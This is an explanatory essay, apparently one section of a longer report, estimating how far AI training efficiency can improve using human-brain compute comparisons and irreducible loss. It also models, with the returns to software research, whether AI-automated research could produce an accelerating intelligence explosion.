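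Whitfill and Gundlach separately estimated how quickly the arithmetic needed to train GPT-2 has fallen since 2019. According to METR, their estimates nearly agree, at a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Their overall totals differ widely because Whitfill's 707x is a reduction in training time on fixed hardware, while Gundlach's 75x is a reduction in cost.

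## How far are today's AI methods from their limits?

Nobody knows how far AI training is from its limit, because nobody has proved a lower bound for it. The best guide is the human brain, which probably learns with much less computation than the largest training runs use. A common estimate of the gap is about 500x, though it could plausibly be 5x or 50,000x. The brain is probably not at the limit either, so the room for improvement could be far larger.

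### Why no theorem sets the limit

The sorting bound, log₂(n!), exists because sorting is an exactly stated problem, which training an AI system is not. Companies want models to be capable, which can mean writing code, proving theorems or answering customers, and the most efficient method for one may be a poor method for another. The goal also changes over time. Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image recognition by holding AlexNet's accuracy fixed, but leading companies no longer aim for that level of accuracy.

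Pretraining loss is a more exact target, but it misses much of what companies want. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among those with equal pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall. So a proof that loss can't fall below some level would not put a ceiling on capability.

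Fixing the text and the loss would still not be enough for a useful bound, because a program that already contained the test text could predict it perfectly without any training. The bound would have to cover unseen text of the same general kind. Nobody has a mathematical description of everything people might write, whereas the possible orders of a list to be sorted are easy to count.

Companies can also change the training data, whereas a sorting program has to accept whatever list it gets. In the experiments by Patel and Han, better data brought a larger gain than better model design. A lower bound for training on one collection of text would not apply to a better collection.

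### The loss that no method can remove

There is a theoretical limit to how well a model can predict text. If half of all writers follow a certain phrase with "toast" and the other half with "cake", the best possible predictor gives each word a probability of one half. Its loss on the next word is then 1 bit, and no amount of computation can reduce it. The average of this unavoidable loss over all text is called the irreducible loss.

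It is the E in the scaling law described earlier. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla scaling law, says E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, meaning its true unpredictability. The fitted value was 1.69 nats per token, so even a perfect predictor would face as much uncertainty as a choice among 5.4 equally likely tokens.

That number is uncertain, partly because the original fitting program stopped too early, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found. The reported error ranges were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, and the original team had probably run fewer than 500. The fitted floor also depends on the type of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a higher floor for diffusion models, which fill in a text gradually instead of writing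 one token at a time. But entropy is a property of the text, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, so the true floor can't depend on the model. A higher fitted floor probably includes some loss that a better method would remove.

The lowest possible loss also falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text, and thought extra context stopped helping after about 100 characters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the experiment with language models. On web pages and Wikipedia articles, the loss per character was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, and it seemed to level off only for poetry. Their results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character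 shrinks to zero as the context grows without limit.

Some estimates suggest that today's models are already close to the floor for short contexts. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from public models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte with a 512-byte context. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, scored 0.638, which is 0.045 above that floor.

Training may still have a lot of room to become more efficient even if the loss has little left to fall, because the floor limits how low the loss can go, not how much compute it takes to get there. Suppose that with today's methods it takes 100x more compute to halve the remaining 0.045, and another 100x to halve it again. A new method that halved it with no extra compute would be a 100x gain, and one that halved it twice would be a 10,000x gain.

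Nor does the floor limit how well a model can do most tasks. A model can't foresee whether a programmer will name a variable "total" or "sum", but it can still write a program that passes every test. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates tasks by what the input leaves open:

- A formal proof or a fully specified program can in principle be perfect.
- A factual question can be too, if the model gets the missing information, for example by looking up a document.
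- Creative writing can't, because readers disagree about what is good.

Majumdar looked at benchmarks where the top models now score about the same. Their scores are almost perfect in mathematics, but most of their writing scores are well below the maximum.

The published losses don't yet show a floor. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes this from OpenAI's figures, but would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. Without the FLOP figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from better methods.

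### The fewest examples a learner needs

For a well-defined learning task, mathematicians can also work out how many examples a learner needs. For example, a learner might have to find a hidden set of switches on a panel of 20, using a lamp that lights when an odd number of the switches in the set are on. There are 2²⁰ possible sets, or about a million, and each trial has two possible outcomes, so, as with sorting, any method needs at least 20 trials in the worst case. Twenty are enough, because the learner can turn on each switch by itself and see whether the lamp lights.

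A theory called PAC learning ("probably approximately correct") covers learners who see random examples and only need to be nearly right. Suppose the true rule is one of H possible rules, and the learner picks any rule that fits all the examples. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the chosen rule is wrong in no more than a fraction ε of cases, it is enough to see

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For the panel, about 1,850 random examples are enough for 99% confidence in a rule that is wrong at most 1% of the time.

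These results don't transfer well to language models. Nobody can list the possible rules of language, and Majumdar notes that the classical theory ignores the internal structure of what the learner is trying to learn. The theory also counts only the examples a learner needs and leaves out the computation. A learner could find the hidden switches by checking all million sets against a few dozen examples, but this would take a lot of arithmetic.

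### The computation in a human lifetime

Since no theorem gives a limit, researchers look at the human brain, a learner that already exists. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several kinds of estimate. Some are based on how neurons and their connections work. Others scale up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate to some extent, such as the visual cortex. Another uses the brain's energy supply to calculate an upper limit on the computation needed.

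Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP for everything they have learned, with a plausible range of 10²² to 10²⁶.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500x the brain estimate. Training compute for leading models has grown about 5x a year, so larger runs have probably taken place since. The table shows how the gap changes if the brain estimate is off by 100x in either direction. The last column uses a hypothetical future run of 10²⁸ FLOP.

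| Computation in 30 years of human learning | Gap to Grok 4 | Gap to a run of 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 50,000x | 1,000,000x |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 500x | 10,000x |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5x | 100x |

Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency has recently improved by 10x a year. At that rate, a 5x gap would close in about eight months, a 500x gap in under three years and a 50,000x gap in under five.

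There may also be no gap. Carlsmith gave a probability of under 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. At that rate, a 30-year-old's learning would have taken 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than any known training run.

Treating these ratios as room for improvement also assumes that the model and the person end up equally capable. Grok 4 stores far more facts than any person, but people can do many things it can't. A company that trains a larger and better model widens the gap in the table even if its methods are no less efficient. The comparison works best for a system that matches people at a specific job.

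### An estimate that goes beyond the brain

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, makes the comparison for an AI system that can do all the work of AI researchers. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, 10,000x the brain estimate. Because both numbers are uncertain, they use a range of 100x to 1,000,000x.

They then estimate how much more efficient learning could be than it is in people:

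| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data | 10x to 100,000x |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3x to 10x |
| Better-quality data | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Going further in the ways the ablest people differ from others | 3x to 10x |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3x to 30x |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3x to 10x |

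Multiplying the low figures together gives about 7,000x, and multiplying the high ones gives about 9 × 10¹³, a range of roughly 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden reduce the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the distance from the AI system to the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. A related forum discussion gives a looser figure of about ten factors of ten for the distance from "physical limits".

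The largest item, more data, depends on applying the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain. Under this law, a model should have about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, which correspond to parameters. If it receives one piece of data a second, it receives only about 10⁹ in 30 years, far too few for that many parameters under this law. A smaller network with far more data could then reach the same performance with about 30,000x less compute. But nobody knows whether the brain follows this law, and one piece of data a second is a crude guess, since the eyes alone take in much more.

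The other items are mostly guesses, as Forethought acknowledges. Even for the low end of its range, Forethought assumes that each of them brings at least a 3x gain. If none of the six brought any gain, the low estimate for improving on human learning would fall from 7,000x to 10x.

Davidson and Houlden's total describes how far capabilities could keep rising with the same amount of compute. Better software would let a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP match what the earlier methods would have achieved with 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Nobody can test what today's methods would do at that scale. The total can't mean that the same system could be trained with 10¹⁶ times less compute, because that would leave 10¹² FLOP, which a single H100 chip can do in about a millisecond.

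The range is also far beyond anything researchers have measured. The biggest training gain Davidson and Houlden cite is about 100x in three years, for GPT-2. Their estimate is best read as a reason to think the limit could be very distant, but it is weak evidence for any particular number.

### Is the brain a fair comparison?

The human brain can still show that efficient learning is possible, even though evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years. Counting evolution's computation as part of learning would make humans look far less efficient. But the genome holds no more than about 10⁹ bits, according to Forethought, which is one bit for every 100,000 synapses. That is too little to store what an adult knows, so the genome mostly has to describe a starting layout and a way of learning. This makes evolution more like the research that designs a model than like the training run.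 Evolution's long search does suggest that a good design may be hard to find.

Brains and chips also suit different algorithms. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse changes in response to nearby activity. A chip can use the same parameters in many places and update the whole network from a single error signal, but it spends a lot of time moving data to and from memory. A method that needs only 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore run slowly on today's chips. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. The computer didn't have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

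This weakens the case for copying the brain but not the case for large gains, because efficient software need not work the way the brain does. The brain is also probably not the best possible learner. Evolution often keeps clumsy designs, such as the nerve in a giraffe that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it began. Still, the gap between AI and the brain is better evidence of room for improvement than any possible gain beyond the brain, because the brain is a working example.

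The most common version of the argument, that people learn from far less data than AI, is weaker than it looks. A method can use little data and a lot of computation, or the reverse. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the small models that Scheibner and colleagues tested, has 1.23 billion parameters and learned from up to 9 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, that took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly a fifteenth of the brain estimate. Yet it saw 9,000 times as many pieces of data as Forethought's figure for a person. (The FLOP figure leaves out the training of the larger models whose outputs it also learned from.)

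This comparison shows that needing a lot of data and needing a lot of compute are separate problems. It doesn't show that the model learns more efficiently than a person, because the model is much less capable. On the figures above, the brain uses about 10¹⁵ FLOP on each piece of data, whereas training Llama 3.2 1B took about 7 billion FLOP per token. A method that learned as much as people do from each example might use more computation than today's methods. It would be most valuable where good data is scarce.

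### Why headroom does not make gains easy to find

If AI training has headroom of 500x or more, it is not about to reach its limit the way comparison sorting did. But the headroom doesn't determine how much research the next doubling will take. Matrix multiplication had plenty of room to improve between 1990 and early 2026, but researchers achieved almost none of that improvement.

Each new gain could also require more research long before a method nears its limit. Forethought assumes that returns to research decline steadily as software approaches its limit, but warns that this could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall early because the remaining improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

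The hardware for human-level learning may have existed for years. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, according to Carlsmith. If the brain estimate is right, Fugaku could have done the 10²⁴ FLOP behind 30 years of human learning in about a month, but nobody knew how to write the software.

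## Can AI-assisted research outrun diminishing returns?

AI-assisted research can outrun diminishing returns if each doubling of efficiency adds more research capacity than the next doubling needs. Economists measure this with the returns to software research (r). If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Published estimates for different kinds of software range from about 0.8 to 3.5 and are very uncertain, so either outcome is possible. Even if r starts above 1, it has to fall as software nears its limit.

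### The growth law

The economist Charles Jones proposed a formula in 1995 for how research turns into growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

- **A** is efficiency, the amount of useful work that software gets out of a given amount of computation. Its growth rate is its proportional increase per year.
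- **E** is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly new gains get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth that the same effort produces by about 29%.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5x as much, for example because they duplicate each other's work.

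The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. Each time efficiency doubles, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep growth steady. That is 1.4x if r is 2, 2x if r is 1, and 4x if r is 0.5. When growth is steady, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from those two rates.

For the economy as a whole, r looks low. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated it at about 0.32 for the United States, and Epoch AI got about 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. At those values, research effort must rise 9- to 16-fold with each doubling of productivity to keep growth steady.

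But ideas can get harder to find even where r is well above 1. Computer chips needed ever more research to keep improving, yet Tom Davidson earlier estimated r for computing hardware at about 7, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times. His figure may be too high.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Writing E as cA, where c is a constant, turns the growth law into:

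growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, the threshold is r = 1.

This table uses made-up values to show the difference. In each row β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| λ | r | Change in growth rate per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% faster | 3.7 years |
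| 0.5 | 1.0 | none | 5 years |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 13% slower | 10 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the formula gives infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years, a point mathematicians call a singularity. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), probably no one in the field expects this to happen literally. Something the formula leaves out would stop the growth first.

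An r below 1 can still mean very fast progress for a while. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, gives an example in which efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but efficiency still rises about 30x in a little under a year. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

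The fast start comes from the jump in research effort when AI takes over the research. If automation raised effort 100x overnight, growth would immediately be about 16x faster if λ is 0.6, or 4x faster if λ is 0.3. This one-off speedup doesn't depend on r, which determines only whether growth then speeds up or slows down.

### What if returns fall along the way?

r must be zero at the limit of what software can do, because no amount of research can bring further gains there. The estimates in the previous section put that limit 6 to 16 factors of ten away.

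Suppose the limit is ten factors of ten away and r falls in a straight line from 1.5 to zero over that distance. It then passes 1 after about 3.3 factors of ten, a gain of roughly 2,000x. Here is how the growth rate would change if λ stayed at 0.6:

| Efficiency gain so far | r | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.5 | 1x |
| 1,000x | 1.05 | 2.4x |
| 1,000,000x | 0.6 | 0.9x |
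| 100,000,000x | 0.3 | 0.02x |
| 10,000,000,000x | 0 | 0 |

If efficiency were growing 10x a year at the start, the first million-fold gain would take about 3.6 years, instead of the six it would take at a constant rate. The next tenfold gain would take about two years, and the one after that about fifteen. So the gains would first speed up and then level off.

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how r changes as software improves. With the same starting value and a limit only 100x away, r would pass 1 after a gain of less than 5x, and the speed-up would be brief.

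### Estimates from other kinds of software

The main estimates of r come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which Epoch AI summarises. They looked at five fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not significantly above 1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90% interval) |
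| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not significantly above 1 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | not significantly above 1 |

Chess has by far the best data. Developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, estimate how many Elo points each update adds. The researchers converted those points into the extra computing time that would have brought the same improvement. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The 95% interval for r is about 0.54 to 1.12 (standard error 0.15), so r for chess is probably below 1 but could be slightly above it.

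The other four fields each had only one measurement of progress, an average growth rate over several years, so the researchers couldn't check whether the growth law fits. They measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. The argument about AI researchers depends on how much compute it takes to run them, but the image-recognition figure measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures the amount of data needed.

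Eth and Davidson are more optimistic. They point out that other improvements, such as better prompting and software that lets a model use tools, add to the gains from better training and could raise r by up to 2x. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might raise it by another 2x. Their best guess for r is therefore about 1 to 4. They lower this to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because part of the past progress may have depended on growing computing power. In a separate analysis, Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that software alone could sustain accelerating progress.

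One of Eth and Davidson's supporting estimates depends heavily on problem size. They take the median improvement in Sherry and Thompson's survey of textbook algorithms, 28% a year, and divide it by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. But the 28% figure is for problems with a billion items. For problems with a thousand items, the median is 6%, and the same calculation gives an r slightly below 1. Eth and Davidson advise taking this estimate "with an especially large grain of salt".

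### Do better models add enough research?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop using figures from the AI companies. They asked how much extra research effort a company gets when its model becomes more capable. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests.

The initial estimate of r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, is about 1, because both have been roughly tripling each year. Doubling efficiency raises a model's index score by about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate without other help, a 4.5-point gain therefore has to double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

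The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was unclear. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about 4x as productive. Even if their estimate is right and the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by only about 9%. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by a little under 50%, but it needs to rise by 100%.

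Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough but was probably getting stronger. In a note on the work, METR (2026) calls this calibration "very loose" and says a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving. The 3x a year comes from Ho and colleagues, while Epoch AI's newer estimate is 10x, with a range from 2x to 50x. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort still triples every year:

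| Yearly efficiency gain | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50x | 3.6 | 4% |

At 10x a year, 9% per point would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x productivity figure is very likely too high. If the true figure is 2x, each point adds only about 4%, which is again too little. Both sets of numbers are plausible, so we can't yet tell from this calculation which side of the threshold the companies are on.

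### Naam's case against an explosion

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose rough figures suggest that the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two. Much of the difference could come from how much AI helps researchers. With their other numbers unchanged, a shortfall of 5x to 10x would mean that AI raised research effort by only about 30% to 65% over those 16 index points. This is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI had made them 1.4x to 2x as productive. At 1.4x, the loop would be about seven times too weak, and at 2x, a little under four times.

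Naam also argues that real research is much harder than the tests used to measure AI. A common measure is the task horizon, which is how long a task, timed by how long a skilled person would need, an AI system can complete at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from test scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the estimates predicted.

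*State of play of AI progress*, on the blog Interconnects, suggests that such gaps arise partly because companies treat popular tests as training goals. Scores can then rise quickly without the models improving equally at everything else.

This is a serious problem for forecasts that extend the test-based trend to tasks lasting months or years. It matters less for the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who use the index only to connect efficiency with research effort. If every point overstated real ability by the same proportion, the error would cancel out, but the calculation would be wrong if scores had become more inflated in recent models, which is possible.

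Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that there were no signs of acceleration. The essay appeared in September, before OpenAI published the figures in which Cotra and Denain found pretraining loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026. Those figures weaken the claim that nothing had sped up, though they don't show whether AI's own research caused the change.

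Growth in resource use is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. This could mean that AI has become very useful for research. It could also mean that research effort has grown much faster than the 3x a year used in the calculation, in which case r is lower than calculated.

Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could lead to a different conclusion. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay, is undecided about an explosion and doubts that the question matters much in practice, because AI is improving so fast anyway.

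### Lambert's "lossy" loop

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argues that AI is improving itself but that this won't lead to a sudden surge in capability. Lambert expected at least a year of rapid progress, as coding assistants made it easier to solve the hard engineering problems of training larger models. The argument is about whether such help can keep accelerating progress on its own.

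The growth law's threshold of r = 1 assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. If some of the benefit is lost, for example because people still have to choose the experiments, the threshold is higher. When doubling efficiency brings only 1.4x as much research effort, r has to be above 2. On Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of just under 1.5x, it has to be above about 1.8. The chess estimate would be well below that, and the image-recognition estimate would probably be below it too.

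Cunningham and colleagues describe another way the loop could weaken. AI agents may get much better at problems with a clear score, such as making code faster, without getting better at finding the ideas behind major breakthroughs. Efficiency gains could then accelerate while progress in most other abilities did not.

But better software can add more to research than the simple model includes. In the model, doubling efficiency only gives a company twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. A company could also use the gain to train a smarter AI researcher, which may solve problems that no number of weaker ones could. For this reason, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the model may give a lower bound on what could happen.

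The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved in the opposite direction from Lambert. In November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects automated research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he had thought this would take most of a decade, but he changed his mind partly because of AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check.

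Success in those fields is good evidence that AI can do difficult research. It is weaker evidence about r, because solving a famous open problem doesn't show how much more work the next improvement in AI training will take.

### Poor measurements and a long extrapolation

Nobody outside the companies can measure research effort well. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of the companies' research budgets is spent running AI models, the input that automation would increase most. Staff numbers, which have grown 2x to 3x a year, include people who do no research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho counted authors or tests, a method that treats a minor contribution the same as a major one.

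The estimated return also depends on how far back research is counted. In the NanoGPT speedrun, including older research moved the estimate from below 1 to above 1. Similar choices affect estimates for any field that draws on decades of work done elsewhere.

These problems make every estimate of r less reliable, but they don't all bias it in the same direction. If companies wasted much of the added effort, the true returns to useful work would be higher than the estimates. If companies benefited from unpaid work by outside researchers, the true returns would be lower. Cunningham and colleagues suggest getting better data cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many people, twice as much computing power, or both.

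A more basic objection is that the law might not hold far beyond the data. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the case for AI rapidly making itself far more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions without enough support. The record for image recognition, for instance, covers only about ten years. The worked example above applies the same law over ten orders of magnitude, with machines replacing human researchers.

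Small changes to the formula can make a large difference over that distance. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, economists use a power of A largely because it is convenient. If the growth rate were instead proportional to the logarithm of A, it would double as efficiency went from 1,000x to 1,000,000x. Progress would keep accelerating, but efficiency would never reach infinity in a finite time.

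The time each pass through the loop takes also matters. If every new AI system takes at least a month to build, efficiency can't become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. This rules out a mathematical singularity but not an extremely fast rise, since twelve monthly improvements of 10x would multiply efficiency by a trillion.

The cycles could also get shorter. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company could use a 30x gain in training efficiency to train a system with 10x more effective compute in a third of the time. They think training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

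The reply to the extrapolation problem is that one can take near-term predictions seriously without trusting the law over ten orders of magnitude. If r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, progress will speed up at first, whatever happens later. Uncertainty about the distant part of the curve mainly affects how long the acceleration lasts. This is a good reply, but it still depends on knowing r at the time AI takes over, and the central estimate for chess, the best-measured field, is below 1.

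### Loops outside software

A software loop that is too weak to accelerate on its own could still do so as part of a larger loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two kinds of feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Progress in one area of research can help another, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher economic output can also pay for more research.

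These effects add up. In the simplified version that Cunningham and colleagues use, growth accelerates if the loops' combined strength is greater than 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade by itself, but economic feedback with a strength of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.1.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change this result as long as automation spread to new tasks quickly enough.

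The simulation shows that growth can accelerate even when r for software is below 1. But that acceleration comes partly from growth in other inputs, including computing power, and the simulation assumes the pace of automation. Chip factories and power stations also take much longer to build than a new version of a program, so these wider loops would probably take effect more slowly than the one in software.

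## Would the gains continue if computing power stopped growing?

Algorithmic gains would probably continue if computing power stopped growing, but more slowly. Some of the most important methods in AI save more compute in larger training runs, so part of what looks like research progress has come from building bigger models. A fixed supply of chips would also limit how many ideas researchers could test.

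The argument that AI could speed up its own development on a fixed number of chips depends on how strong these two effects are. There is no direct evidence, because the supply of chips has never stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year.

### Small gains on small models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace the 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated back to particular inventions. They ran ablation experiments on a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one part at a time for an alternative and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

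| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67x |
| Marking each token's position with a rotation | 1.44x |
| Newer activation function (the formula applied inside each layer) | 1.17x |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05x |

These gains don't multiply as neatly as people usually assume. If they did, four changes that researchers made to the transformer after 2017 would together have made it 3.55x more efficient, but a model with all four was only 1.33x more efficient than one with none. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts were built for a different engine, so the test would overstate the modern engine's value.

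The full modern transformer was 7.9x more efficient than an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Adding published estimates for inventions the team couldn't easily test, such as better data and the mixture-of-experts design, brings the total to about 76x. The 22,000x figure is about 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with the training run

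The missing gains may appear only in larger training runs. To check, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and measured how quickly the loss fell as compute rose. After they subtracted their estimate of the irreducible loss, 1.9 nats, the remaining loss was proportional to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is training compute. So using ten times as much compute cuts the remaining loss by about 14% for an LSTM and about 19% for a transformer.

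Because that small difference compounds, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9x in the smallest comparison and 29x at a lower target loss. Based on the fitted curves, it was about 77x for the training runs of 2017. Changes made after 2017 had almost no effect on the slope, so their gains should stay about the same at any size.

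The other gain that grows with scale comes from balancing model size against the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a company would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

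The two recipes are almost equally good at modest scale, but the newer one's advantage grows with compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain is about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and 18x at 10²⁴. Many companies never said which recipe they followed, so nobody knows how much compute the newer one saved in practice.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the team takes as typical of notable models in 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a gain of 352x, the better balance 3.7x and everything else 2.6x. Together they give about 3,360x, or 11.7 doublings. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88%.

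The 3,360x figure is very uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP uses tens of thousands of times more compute than any of them. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485x or 35,860x. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since few people have tried to train large ones. The 88% share is more robust, because the two changes account for most of the gain in all these variations.

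### Progress without new ideas

When gains depend on scale, a developer can appear to be improving its algorithms when it is only using more compute. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time and no new ideas. Its methods appear to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM. But they are 2x more efficient than an ordinary transformer every year, so that comparison shows no progress. If the company stopped adding compute, the annual gain relative to the LSTM would also fall to zero.

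Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of the MIT results to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if compute had stayed fixed. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400x (about 3.5x a year) for models trained with ever more compute, but only 155x (about 1.9x a year) for models held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155x gain came from the transformer, without which the rate would be much lower.

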